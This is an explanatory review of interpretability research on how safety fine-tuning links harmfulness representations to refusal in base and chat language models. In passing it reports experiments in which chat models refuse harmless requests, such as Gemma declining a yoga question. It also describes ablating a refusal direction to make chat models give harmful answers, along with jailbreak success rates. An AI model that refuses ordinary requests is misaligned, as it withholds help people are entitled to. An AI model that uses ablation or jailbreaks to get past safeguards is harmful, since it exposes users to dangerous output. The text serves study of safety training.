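# How safety fine-tuning builds refusal on pretrained representations

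## Base models, safety fine-tuning and how the two are compared

A *base model* is a large language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline requests that could do harm, which produces a *chat model*. *Safety fine-tuning* is the part of this later training that teaches refusal. Many developers publish the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of both versions, so researchers can give both the same request and compare how each processes it internally.

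When asked for detailed instructions on breaking into someone's house, Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, answers "I cannot fulfill your request" and explains why at some length. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses this example and compares the chat model with its base model on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. A GPT-4 judge rated 68.6% of the base model's outputs as harmful and none of the chat model's. For Google's Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% for the base model and 2.1% for the fine-tuned version.

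Safety training may build much of the mechanism that makes a chat model refuse, or it may connect parts that were already there. By the end of pretraining, a model has been trained on a great deal of text about burglary, for example, and a great deal in which people turn requests down. It may already have an internal signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and ways to say no, with only a weak link between the two. Researchers have not settled the question. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models already contain weak refusal circuits, small sets of components that can produce refusals on their own, but that these circuits shift as safety training goes on.

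### From text prediction to refusal

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) divides training into three stages. In pretraining, the model gains its knowledge and abilities by learning to predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Instruction tuning then teaches it to follow the instructions in a prompt. Neither stage limits which tasks the model will attempt, so developers add safety fine-tuning to set that limit.

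In real training runs, the line between a base model and a fine-tuned one is less clear. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of more selective data, then an extension to long documents, and finally the post-training that turns the base model into a chat model. For the 32-billion-parameter version, producing the base model took about 47 days on a large cluster, and post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to choose settings. But midtraining deliberately includes instruction data to prepare the model for post-training, so the "base" model has already been trained on some of what instruction tuning teaches.

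This problem was harder in *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), because two of the three base models studied, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, came from companies that disclose little about their pretraining text, which may contain synthetic data or have been filtered for unsafe content. Also, most published pairs have no version between the base model and the finished chat model, so a difference between the two could come from instruction tuning as easily as from safety tuning.

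Safety fine-tuning takes several forms. Supervised fine-tuning pairs harmful requests with written refusals and raises the probability of each token in those refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model and trains directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting training data, explains. Unlearning, in the version Jain and colleagues studied, raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the harmful one. Adversarial training finds inputs or changes to the model's internal activations that make it comply, and trains it to refuse anyway.

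### What happens between request and reply

All the models in question are transformers. Each token of the prompt starts out as a vector, a list of (typically) several thousand numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It adds to it, and the running total is the *residual stream*. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two additions that each layer makes for the token at position *i* roughly as follows:

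x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "house" comes to include some information about "break into". The MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Because each layer adds its output to a running total, experimenters can add or subtract a vector of their own, and the later layers will use the changed total as input.

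Before a request reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a *chat template*. The template puts a marker before the request to open the user's turn, and markers after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. The few template tokens after the request are the natural place to look for refusal, because by then the model has read the whole request but has not started its reply. Arditi and colleagues took their measurements at these tokens.

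Base models are not specifically trained to follow chat templates. In the experiments of Kissane and colleagues, the Qwen base model handled the chat format, but the Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, so they had to adjust the format for it. For the older LLaMA 1, they left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, so that it would not lead the base model to act like an assistant. They also warn against giving too much weight to exact refusal rates for base models, since small changes to the prompt can shift them a lot.

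The comparison also depends on how refusals are counted. The *refusal rate* is usually the share of responses that contain typical phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This works well on chat models, whose refusals are formulaic, but less well on base models, which may decline in some other way or ramble. A rambling answer is neither a refusal nor harmful help, so a base model's refusal rate and harmfulness rate need not add up to 100%. For this reason, Arditi and colleagues scored the two separately, using a second model to judge whether the text was harmful.

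### Finding a direction and testing it

A researcher can record the residual stream at one layer and one template position for many harmful and many harmless requests. Each request is then a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the researcher can check whether the harmful points are separate from the harmless ones.

A *linear probe* learns a weight vector w and a number b such that w·h + b is positive for activations h from one group and negative for the other. The *difference-in-means direction* is the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one, so it requires no learning. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) describes both and notes that the probe's direction is often more precise.

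Neither tool shows that the model uses what it finds. A probe might succeed by picking up the vocabulary that questions about crime tend to share, while refusal depended on something else entirely. To find out, researchers intervene on the computation. They can add the difference vector d to the activations of a harmless request and see whether the model now refuses:

h′ = h + d

Or they can ablate the direction. With r as the vector d scaled to length one, ablation subtracts from h its projection on r:

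h′ = h − (r·h) r

As a two-dimensional example, suppose activations average (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is d = (2, 0), so r = (1, 0), and a probe's boundary might lie halfway between the averages, where the first coordinate equals 2. A request with activation (2.5, 0.5) falls on the harmful side. Ablation subtracts its component along r, (2.5, 0), and leaves (0, 0.5). The second coordinate, which might encode the request's language, is unchanged. Adding d to a harmless request at (1, 0.5) gives (3, 0.5), close to the harmful average. Ablation sets the first coordinate to 0 for every request, harmful or not. Harmless requests average 1 in that coordinate, so ablation does not turn a harmful request into a typical harmless one.

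Arditi and colleagues applied these tests in 2024 to 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means vectors at many layers and template positions, and kept the one that best suppressed and induced refusal. Ablating that single direction sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused and said that yoga could be dangerous. In the largest model of each family, ablation changed scores on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics by at most 1.5 percentage points, but accuracy consistently fell on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

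On another benchmark, with each model's default system prompt in place, the intervention produced harmful answers to 84.3% of requests in Qwen 14B but only 4.4% in Llama-2 70B, a gap that seems to depend largely on how each family responds to its system prompt. Arditi and colleagues presented the work as an existence proof. They noted that "refusal direction" describes what the vector does under intervention, and that the vector might instead stand for "harm" or "danger". Because all 13 models were chat models, the experiment could not show whether safety training had created the direction or only made use of one that already existed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found clearly different directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, although adding any of them raised the refusal rate in much the same way.

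### Four meanings of "thin layer"

A common summary of such results is that safety training is a thin layer on top of the base model, or that it is "shallow" or "superficial". *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) has a typical version. In a single paragraph it calls post-training alignment fundamentally shallow, on the grounds that fine-tuning on ten adversarial examples can undo it, that it changes mainly the first few output tokens, that it needs only a small fraction of the neurons and that one direction can mediate it. These are findings about quite different things. The phrase "thin layer" can mean any of at least four claims:

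- The weight change is small: the weights after safety fine-tuning differ little from the weights before.
- Safety training reuses existing features: it connects representations from pretraining and builds few new ones.
- It acts on few tokens: the chat model's predictions depart from the base model's mainly at the start of a reply.
- It is easy to reverse: a little further training, or a simple intervention, brings the harmful answers back.

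The size of a weight change cannot establish whether fine-tuning reused pretrained features. Jain and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning altered the MLP weights only minimally, yet the change wrote mostly into directions that the old weight matrix did not produce. This result does not refute reuse. Their main evidence comes from a small transformer they trained on an artificial grammar, with parallel measurements on Llama models, and a direction that is new to one matrix may already be used elsewhere in the network. A large update would not rule out reuse either, since it could consist only of stronger connections between old features.

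The claim that safety fine-tuning mainly affects the first few tokens is about the model's output, not the size of the change inside the model. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of base and chat models throughout harmful answers and found by far the largest differences in the first few tokens. A large internal change could produce this pattern if it affected only the choice of the first words, and a tiny weight change might affect every token of a reply, for example by switching the model into another language.

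How easily a mechanism can be reversed depends more on its weakest point than on its size. If safety training had built a new detector of harmful requests across twenty layers, but the detector influenced the reply through only one direction, ablating that direction would remove the detector's entire effect. Easy reversal therefore doesn't show that safety training added little. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that studies tracing refusal to a few components support the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular, but do not show that safety as a whole is a filter attached at the end.

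The same confusion surrounds a broader idea, the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that models acquire nearly all their knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly selects a style of answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the few-token finding as closely related to this hypothesis but leaves the deeper connection to future work. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out that its supporters had argued from seemingly unrelated findings that a model can be adapted with a few examples, a few parameters or just a good prompt. They propose a common scale, the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using the model's weights. A shorter program means that more of what the task requires was already in the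 model.

Whether a capability is "already there" in a pretrained model is a matter of degree, measured here by the size of the program needed to bring it out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested tasks covering mathematics, translation and instruction following, and for some of them a 151-kilobyte program could get strong performance from a language model. Reaching the best scores with only the pretrained weights typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. They did not measure refusal, but if it behaves like these tasks, a base model could contain most of what refusing requires and still need a good deal of training before it refuses reliably.

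## Recognising harmful requests before safety training, and refusing them after

To refuse a request because it is harmful, a model must represent harmful and harmless requests differently and link that difference to refusal words such as "I cannot". Base models already represent the difference, at least in the sense that a simple classifier can find it in their activations. The link to refusal words is much weaker in these models, and in the studies that measured both, safety training changed the link far more than the difference.

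### Reading harmfulness in a base model

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues asked whether safety training creates the refusal direction or takes it over from the base model. They gave samples of 128 harmful and harmless instructions to four chat models and to the corresponding base models, with a newline after each instruction, and recorded the activation at that newline in every layer. They then compared each activation h with the chat model's refusal direction r by cosine similarity:

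cos(h, r) = (h·r) / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the base models, much as in the chat models, it was high on harmful instructions and low on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the representation already exists in the base model and that safety fine-tuning repurposes it for refusal.

This goes a little further than the measurement. The test did not add or ablate the direction in the base models, so it shows that base-model activations vary along the direction, but not that the variation has any effect there. Experiments that carry directions from one model to the other address this. The direction also captures only the difference between two collections of prompts, with harmful instructions taken from safety benchmarks and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. If the two collections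 also differ in phrasing, that difference contributes to the direction, and base-model activations would reflect it too.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using activations from base and chat models in five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They chose weak classifiers so that high accuracy would mean the activations already separated the two kinds of prompt. They used two: a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with a flat boundary, and a neural network with one layer of 100 neurons. Both read the activation at the last token of the prompt. Accuracy was near chance on the raw token embeddings, before any layer had run, but approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% a few layers later. The classifiers did about as well on base models as on chat models.

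*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares base and safety-trained models using AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three base models reached 0.907 to 0.944, and their safety-trained versions reached 0.946 to 0.976. The safety-trained models do slightly better, but most of the separation was there before safety training.

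### What the classifiers may be reading

Like any probe, these classifiers can show that information is present in the model's representations, but not that the model uses it. A base model can be expected to encode that a passage is about burglary simply because this helps it predict the next word.

It is also unclear what the classifiers detect. Zhou and colleagues ran two controls, on chat models only. In the first, they shuffled 500 harmless prompts, split them arbitrarily in half and trained the classifiers to tell the halves apart. Accuracy stayed near 50% for most models and below 68% on average for the rest, so the classifiers were not simply memorising. In the second, the classifiers had to distinguish harmless prompts written by GPT-4 from those written by Claude 3 Opus. Accuracy was about 95%, even though the topics were very similar. Claude's prompts were longer, averaging 13.9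 tokens against 9.8, but Zhou and colleagues could not say whether length was the reason.

This second control is a serious problem for the main result. The harmful prompts came from three published benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude wrote all the harmless ones. A classifier that can tell GPT-4's prompts from Claude's could probably tell both from a benchmark's, and might score above 95% without detecting harm. The near-chance score on the embeddings does little to rule this out, since the embedding of the last token contains nothing about the words before it.

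*False Sense of Security* (2025) tested for this kind of shortcut by replacing the harmful content of benchmark prompts with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. In one set-up, a classifier's accuracy fell from 100% on the original prompts of AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful instructions, to 27.5% on the harmless versions, which suggests that it still flagged most of them as harmful. The paper attributes this to the way the instructions are phrased and to certain trigger words.

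An untrained network is a useful baseline because it has learned nothing about harm. In an exploratory forum post, *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace computed harmfulness directions at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B. Near the start, when the weights were almost random, the directions already reached an AUROC of about 0.9. When the test prompts made the same requests in different words, the early scores dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8, then rose again as training continued. Much of a 0.9 score can therefore come from shared words, but the later rise suggests that pretraining adds something that carries over to new wording.

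*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also found mixed results when it trained probes on base models from four families. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes did clearly better than predictions based on the words alone. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, such as a question about killing a frozen computer program. Base models probably represent something about harm beyond vocabulary, but they separate it from alarming language far less cleanly than the figures above 95% imply.

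Behaviour can also provide evidence, without a probe, that safety training builds on the base model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 base models with a billion parameters each, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order. They then measured how often the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of 3,212 *jailbreaks*, prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past refusal. The failure rates of two models built on the same base model had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the base models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data also differed.

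Some property of the individual base model therefore persists through safety training and affects which requests the chat model refuses. The effect was about as large when Chang and colleagues used other public safety data. Their experiment does not show whether the chat model inherits the harmfulness representation or something else, such as how the base model handles role-play, odd formatting or long prompts.

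### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Base models can already tell many harmful requests from harmless ones. To find out what they lack, Zhou and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which takes a vector from an earlier layer and applies the model's final conversion from vectors to token scores, skipping the remaining layers. In the middle layers of chat models, harmful prompts produced words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", while harmless prompts produced words such as "sure" and "glad". In the middle layers of base models, both kinds of prompt tended to produce the same formatting word, such as "answer" or the Italian "quelle".

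Zhou and colleagues describe safety training as linking an early judgement about the prompt to these refusal or acceptance words. To test this causally, they replaced the middle-layer activation at the end of a harmful prompt with an average from harmless prompts. The share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B answered rose from 0.2% to 23.6%, but in Llama-2-7B it rose only from 0% to 1.7%. The replacement removes any information about harm at that position as well as the link to refusal, so the test cannot show which removal caused the increase.

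In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that chat models had answered and harmless ones they had refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template's closing markers. They chose these positions because chat models refused the same requests far less often when the closing markers were missing.

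Researchers compared the activations of mishandled requests with two clusters from correctly handled ones, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless requests. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster. At the last token of the prompt, they were closer to the accepted cluster. Harmless requests that the model refused shifted the other way, from the harmless cluster to the refused one. Over the few template tokens between the two positions, the activations went from being grouped by whether the request was harmful to being grouped by whether the model would refuse it.

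The difference between the two cluster centres at the instruction's last token gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so to distinguish their effects, the researchers needed a task in which the two directions would lead to different answers.

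In the *reply inversion* task, the model reads a request and should answer "Certainly" if it could cause harm or "No" if it could not. For a request about making a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the normal answer is "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed it to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction. The bomb example separates the two directions most clearly, because adding the refusal direction should have made "Certainly" more likely if that direction represented harm. Instead, it pushed the model towards "No", even though "No" meant that the request was safe.

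A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a forum post on the same work, objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer. The reply conceded much of this, explaining that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name. The direction seems to promote words that express refusal, which may be shallower than a concept of declining. According to the reply, a model not instructed to answer "Certainly" or "No" would probably decline in some cases and still answer something like "No" in others.

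The distinction can also help detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues report that a detector built on the harmfulness clusters caught 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion techniques on Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, caught 17.8%. Some jailbreaks therefore weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the reply begins, and proposes training that couples the two.

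All of these experiments used chat models, so they cannot show which of the two signals came first. The work on base models suggests that the harmfulness signal did, but the studies used different prompts, positions and models. Answering the question directly requires measuring both signals in the same models before and after safety training.

### Measuring refusal layer by layer

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) did this for 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used JailbreakBench, which pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one whose sentence structure is closely matched. This removes some of the shortcuts that weaken the earlier classifier results, though the paired requests still differ in topic words.

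As a measure of harm recognition, they trained a linear probe on the update that each attention or MLP module adds to the residual stream, using 70 of the pairs, and tested it on the other 30. For refusal, they used a version of the logit lens. At any point in the network, the state h gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, z. The *refusal evidence score* compares two short lists of tokens:

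RES(h) = log Σ exp z(r) − log Σ exp z(c)

The first sum runs over eight refusal tokens, including "I", "Sorry", "cannot" and "unable". The second runs over eight compliance tokens, including "Sure", "Here", "First" and "Step". The model turns logits into probabilities by dividing each exponential by the same total, so the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the refusal tokens' total probability to the compliance tokens' total probability. A score of 0 means the two lists are equally likely, and a score of 1 means the refusal tokens are together about 2.7 times as likely as the compliance tokens.

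The *refusal writing score* (RWS) is the change in this evidence when a module adds its update. With x for the state entering a layer, x̃ for the state after attention and x′ for the state after the MLP:

RWS(attention) = RES(x̃) − RES(x)

RWS(MLP) = RES(x′) − RES(x̃)

Finally, Weng and colleagues averaged each module's score over the harmful requests and subtracted its average over the harmless ones:

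ΔRWS = mean RWS on harmful requests − mean RWS on harmless requests

Suppose an MLP raises the evidence from 0.5 to 2.5 on harmful requests and from 0.5 to 1.0 on harmless ones. Its writing scores are 2.0 and 0.5, so the gap is 1.5. Subtracting the harmless score matters because "I" is on the refusal list but also begins many helpful replies. If training only made a model start more answers with "I", whatever the request, both averages would rise by a similar amount and the gap would barely change.

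### What changed between base and chat models

Probes detected harmfulness about as well before post-training as after it, with no systematic increase in their average scores for either attention or MLP updates. In all 36 models, harmfulness was easier to detect from attention updates than from MLP updates, especially in the early layers. Adding the early attention updates also made harmful and harmless requests easier to separate in the residual stream, while adding the MLP updates made no difference or slightly reduced the separation. This makes sense if attention collects information from the relevant words across the request and the MLPs receive a vector that already contains it.

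Refusal writing did change. Summed over all layers, the MLPs' gap between harmful and harmless requests rose in all 18 pairs. For attention it rose in only 12. Weng and colleagues also measured how far the modules worked against each other, whether their writing favoured refusal words in particular, and where in the network it occurred:

| Measure | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Negative writing relative to positive, MLPs | 0.78 | 0.32 |
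| Negative writing relative to positive, attention | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Specificity to refusal words, MLPs | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Specificity to refusal words, attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| Share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of layers (median) | 23.01% | 63.86% |

The first two rows show cancellation. In base models, some MLPs raised the gap, but others lowered it by 0.78 units for every unit raised. In chat models, the MLPs mostly pushed the gap in the same direction. Attention layers cancelled more than they contributed, even after training.

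Chat models may simply produce larger updates, which would raise almost any score of this kind. To control for this, Weng and colleagues built 16 pairs of control lists from other tokens and measured specificity, the positive writing for the refusal lists divided by the median for the controls. A specificity of 1 means no preference for refusal words. The MLPs' specificity was 1.10 in the base models and 4.20 after training, and it rose in every pair of base and chat models.

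Six of the chat models, all from the Qwen family, can write out their reasoning before they answer. Harmfulness remained readable throughout the reasoning, though less clearly in the middle. The MLPs' refusal writing was weak at three points spread through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 just before the first word of the visible answer. With reasoning switched off, the median at the same point was 13.94, so the jump does not require the model to reason about the request first.

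The two measurements can also help diagnose a model's mistakes. Jailbreaks that disguised a harmful request as an ordinary task, such as text editing, weakened both harm recognition and refusal writing. Other jailbreaks weakened recognition less but still produced little refusal writing. Harmless requests that a model wrongly refused had higher harm recognition scores than those it answered. Weng and colleagues used both scores to choose a short safety or helpfulness reminder for each prompt. Across eight models, the reminders cut the success rate on a set of previously successful jailbreaks from 96.0% to 35.2%, and the refusal rate on a set of previously refused harmless requests from 88.7% to 55.7%.

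### Testing the path from attention to the MLPs

Weng and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness that can be read from attention updates is connected to the refusal that MLP updates write. In chat models, they ran a harmful request and its harmless counterpart, then inserted the attention updates from the harmful run into the harmless one at a chosen set of layers. If attention supplies the information that leads to refusal, the model should lean towards refusing the harmless request.

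A second version of the experiment inserted the attention updates and then reset the MLP updates in a set of later layers to their values from the original harmless run. Any effect that disappears must have depended on those MLPs. Suppose the final refusal evidence is 1 in the original run, 5 with the inserted attention updates, and 2 when the MLPs are also reset. The insertion adds 4, and resetting the MLPs removes 3 of that 4, or 75%.

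With reasoning switched off, resetting the MLPs to their original values removed 64% of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, 65% in Qwen3-8B and 82% in Gemma-4-12B. The models' replies changed accordingly. Gemma refused 14 of 100 harmless requests normally, 58 after the attention updates, and 16 once the MLPs were reset. Qwen3-8B refused 11, 39 and 14, respectively.

Resetting attention updates in the same later layers was much less effective. On held-out prompts, resetting the MLPs removed between 26.5% and 82.8% of the effect, depending on the model. Resetting attention removed 19.2% of the effect in one model and made it larger in the other two.

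The pathway is clearer in some models than in others. In Qwen3.5-9B, resetting the MLPs removed only 19% of the effect, and inserting the attention updates did not change the number of refusals. In Gemma-4-12B, resetting a random set of later MLPs removed 73.5% of the effect, compared with 82.3% for the selected set, so many layers seem to contribute. Because all the models were chat models, the experiment explains how finished models refuse, but it does not show that the same path was missing or weaker before training.

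### What a list of refusal words can miss

The refusal evidence score counts only the words on its lists, so a model that declines by changing the subject, asking a question in return or replying in another language could score low. Weng and colleagues therefore repeated parts of the analysis on three models with other lists, including some drawn from the opening words of each chat model's own refusals and answers. The score rose from base to chat in all 12 combinations of model and list, and MLPs contributed more to it than attention in 11 of them, so the result probably doesn't depend on one choice of words. But all the lists are based on how chat models begin a refusal. If a base model tends to decline in some other way, they would understate its ability to refuse before training.

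The score may also attribute refusal to layers that are too late in the network, because it credits the module that makes refusal readable as words. Suppose a middle layer determines that the model will refuse, but represents this in a form that the final conversion step cannot turn into words. If a late MLP then converts it into "I cannot", the score credits the late MLP. Zhou and colleagues found refusal words in the middle layers of their chat models, which suggests that at least part of the process happens earlier.

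The main comparison also treated base and chat models differently. Weng and colleagues gave the chat models their usual template and measured them just before the answer, but measured the base models at the last token of the input. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from the template, which marks where an answer should begin.

Six pairs were measured again with identical plain text ending in "Assistant response:", with both models read at the final colon. The total MLP gap was still larger in the chat model in all six pairs, but the size of the increase varied widely. The gap went from 1.1 to 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and from −1.7 to 7.8 in Gemma-4-12B, but only from 0.66 to 1.06 in Qwen3.5-9B. The shift towards late layers was less consistent, as the last quarter's share rose in only two of the six pairs. Stronger refusal writing therefore looks like a real effect of post-training,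 but its concentration near the end of the network seems to depend partly on the chat format.

Before any post-training, five of the six base models already wrote at least somewhat more refusal evidence for harmful requests than for harmless ones. On the same plain text, the Qwen2.5-7B base model had an MLP gap of 4.9, slightly above the 4.7 of the Gemma-2-9B chat model. Scores from different families are not strictly comparable, because their logits can differ in scale.

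## Why models refuse some requests before any safety training

Base models already refuse some harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% of them on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both kinds of model refused only about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

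Yu and colleagues found rates in the same range in 2026. On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions, Llama-3-8B refused 48.04%, Qwen-2.5-7B 35.15% and Mistral-7B 15.63%. The Mistral figure may not be for a base model, because the appendices list the instruction-tuned version. Yu and colleagues say they used that version in their training experiments because the base version did not reliably follow the instruction format.

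Both groups could suppress the refusals in most of these models by intervening on the models' internals, so the refusals are unlikely to be chance matches with a list of phrases. There are three main explanations for them: ordinary text contains refusals, ChatGPT's replies may have leaked into web data, and developers may have added instruction data to the pretraining data or filtered harmful text out of it.

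### Refusals in ordinary text

If a prompt labels the speakers "User" and "Assistant", a refusal may simply be a good prediction of what comes next. Readers made this point in the comments on Kissane and colleagues' post. One wrote that assistants often turn down harmful instructions, and another added that a base model would probably predict less scrupulous replies from a "henchman".

One of the post's authors suggested an even simpler explanation, which is that people online very often say they can't help because they don't know how. This could lead a model to refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones even if it had no concept of harm. Fewer people can explain how to build a bomb than how to bake a cake, so an honest "I don't know" is a more likely reply to a question about bombs.

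LLaMA 1 is the best test of this explanation among the three models, because its web data was collected before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were often short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. LLaMA 1 also often responded that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out, which Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals". They also learned from Qi and colleagues that the Llama-2 7B base model, with a knowledge cutoff of September 2022, refuses some requests too.

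A follow-up to the post tested Pythia 12B, whose training data, the Pile, dates from 2020. With plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, the model refused 13% of harmful requests and often produced nonsense. Adding Vicuna's system prompt, which describes an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", raised the refusal rate to 100%. Many of these refusals again cited a lack of ability.

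That prompt describes a polite AI assistant without mentioning harm or refusal, yet it changed the prediction of a model that could not have learned from ChatGPT. Without a figure for harmless requests under the same prompt, however, it is unclear how much of the 100% was a response to harm. A model that responded to every question by saying it was unable to answer would also score 100%.

### Leaked chatbot replies and curated data

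Base models can refuse without training on leaked ChatGPT replies, as LLaMA 1 and Pythia do. Such replies may still explain how newer base models refuse. Many refusals from the Qwen and Gemma base models closely resembled those of chat models, as one would expect if their pretraining text contained chatbot transcripts. LLaMA 1's refusals were cruder, but Kissane and colleagues caution that this could reflect lower ability rather than cleaner data, since LLaMA 1 is a weaker model and sometimes just repeats the instruction.

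Leaks are also hard to distinguish from data the developers added on purpose. A commenter on the post quoted the Qwen2 technical report, in which the Qwen team says it used earlier Qwen models to write synthetic pretraining data and added "high-quality multi-task instruction data". The team says it added the instruction data "similar to previous Qwen models", which suggests that Qwen 1.5, the version Kissane and colleagues tested, was also pretrained on such data. A base model trained this way could learn to refuse from example conversations in its pretraining data.

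Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Filtering can raise the share of harmful requests in the text that are followed by a refusal, without adding any refusals. Suppose the raw text contains 100 harmful requests, 60 followed by an answer and 40 by a refusal. If a filter removes 45 of the answered requests, 15 answers and 40 refusals remain, and the share of refusals rises from 40% to 73%. One commenter first thought filtering explained Gemma's refusals better than leaked ChatGPT text did, but withdrew the argument because LLaMA 1 also refuses. The commenter still thought it plausible that filtering and leaked text together explain why modern base models refuse more eloquently.

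*Beyond Safe Data* provides direct experimental evidence that pretraining text can make a base model safer. It compared base models trained with and without safety reflections in their pretraining text. On one jailbreak benchmark, before any fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary base model, 2.92% against a model trained with the reflections, and 1.01% against a model trained with a variant of the method. A lower attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model refuses more often, and no one has shown that Qwen's or Gemma's developers did anything similar.

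Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, infer from the refusals of Qwen2.5 base models that the models' pretraining data contains examples relevant to alignment. Another of their experiments fits this inference. They set to zero a very small set of weights that each model used to generate harmful answers, then measured refusal rates again. The rate rose from 48% to 79% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model but fell from 23% to 13% in the Mistral-7B-v0.3 base model. Qwen, unlike Mistral, seems to have already learned a refusal response that it could fall back on when it could no longer answer.

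### What Olmo's public data can show

Outsiders have to guess what the Qwen and Gemma pretraining data contained, but they can search Olmo's public data for refusals and test the model at each stage of training.

Ettinger and colleagues midtrained Olmo 3 on data that included a sample of the conversations used to fine-tune Tülu 3 (an earlier chat model), part of Flan (a collection of language tasks written as instructions), and a range of worked reasoning traces. They separated the messages in the conversations with blank lines instead of chat markers because, in trials, models trained on the markers kept producing them in their answers.

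Orgad and colleagues measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 refused at each stage of its training. The rate was 33% after the main pretraining run, 45% after midtraining and 50% after the extension to long documents, which reused midtraining data for about two thirds of its tokens. After supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, it was 46%. By this measure, the finished base model refused about as often as the first version trained to be an assistant.

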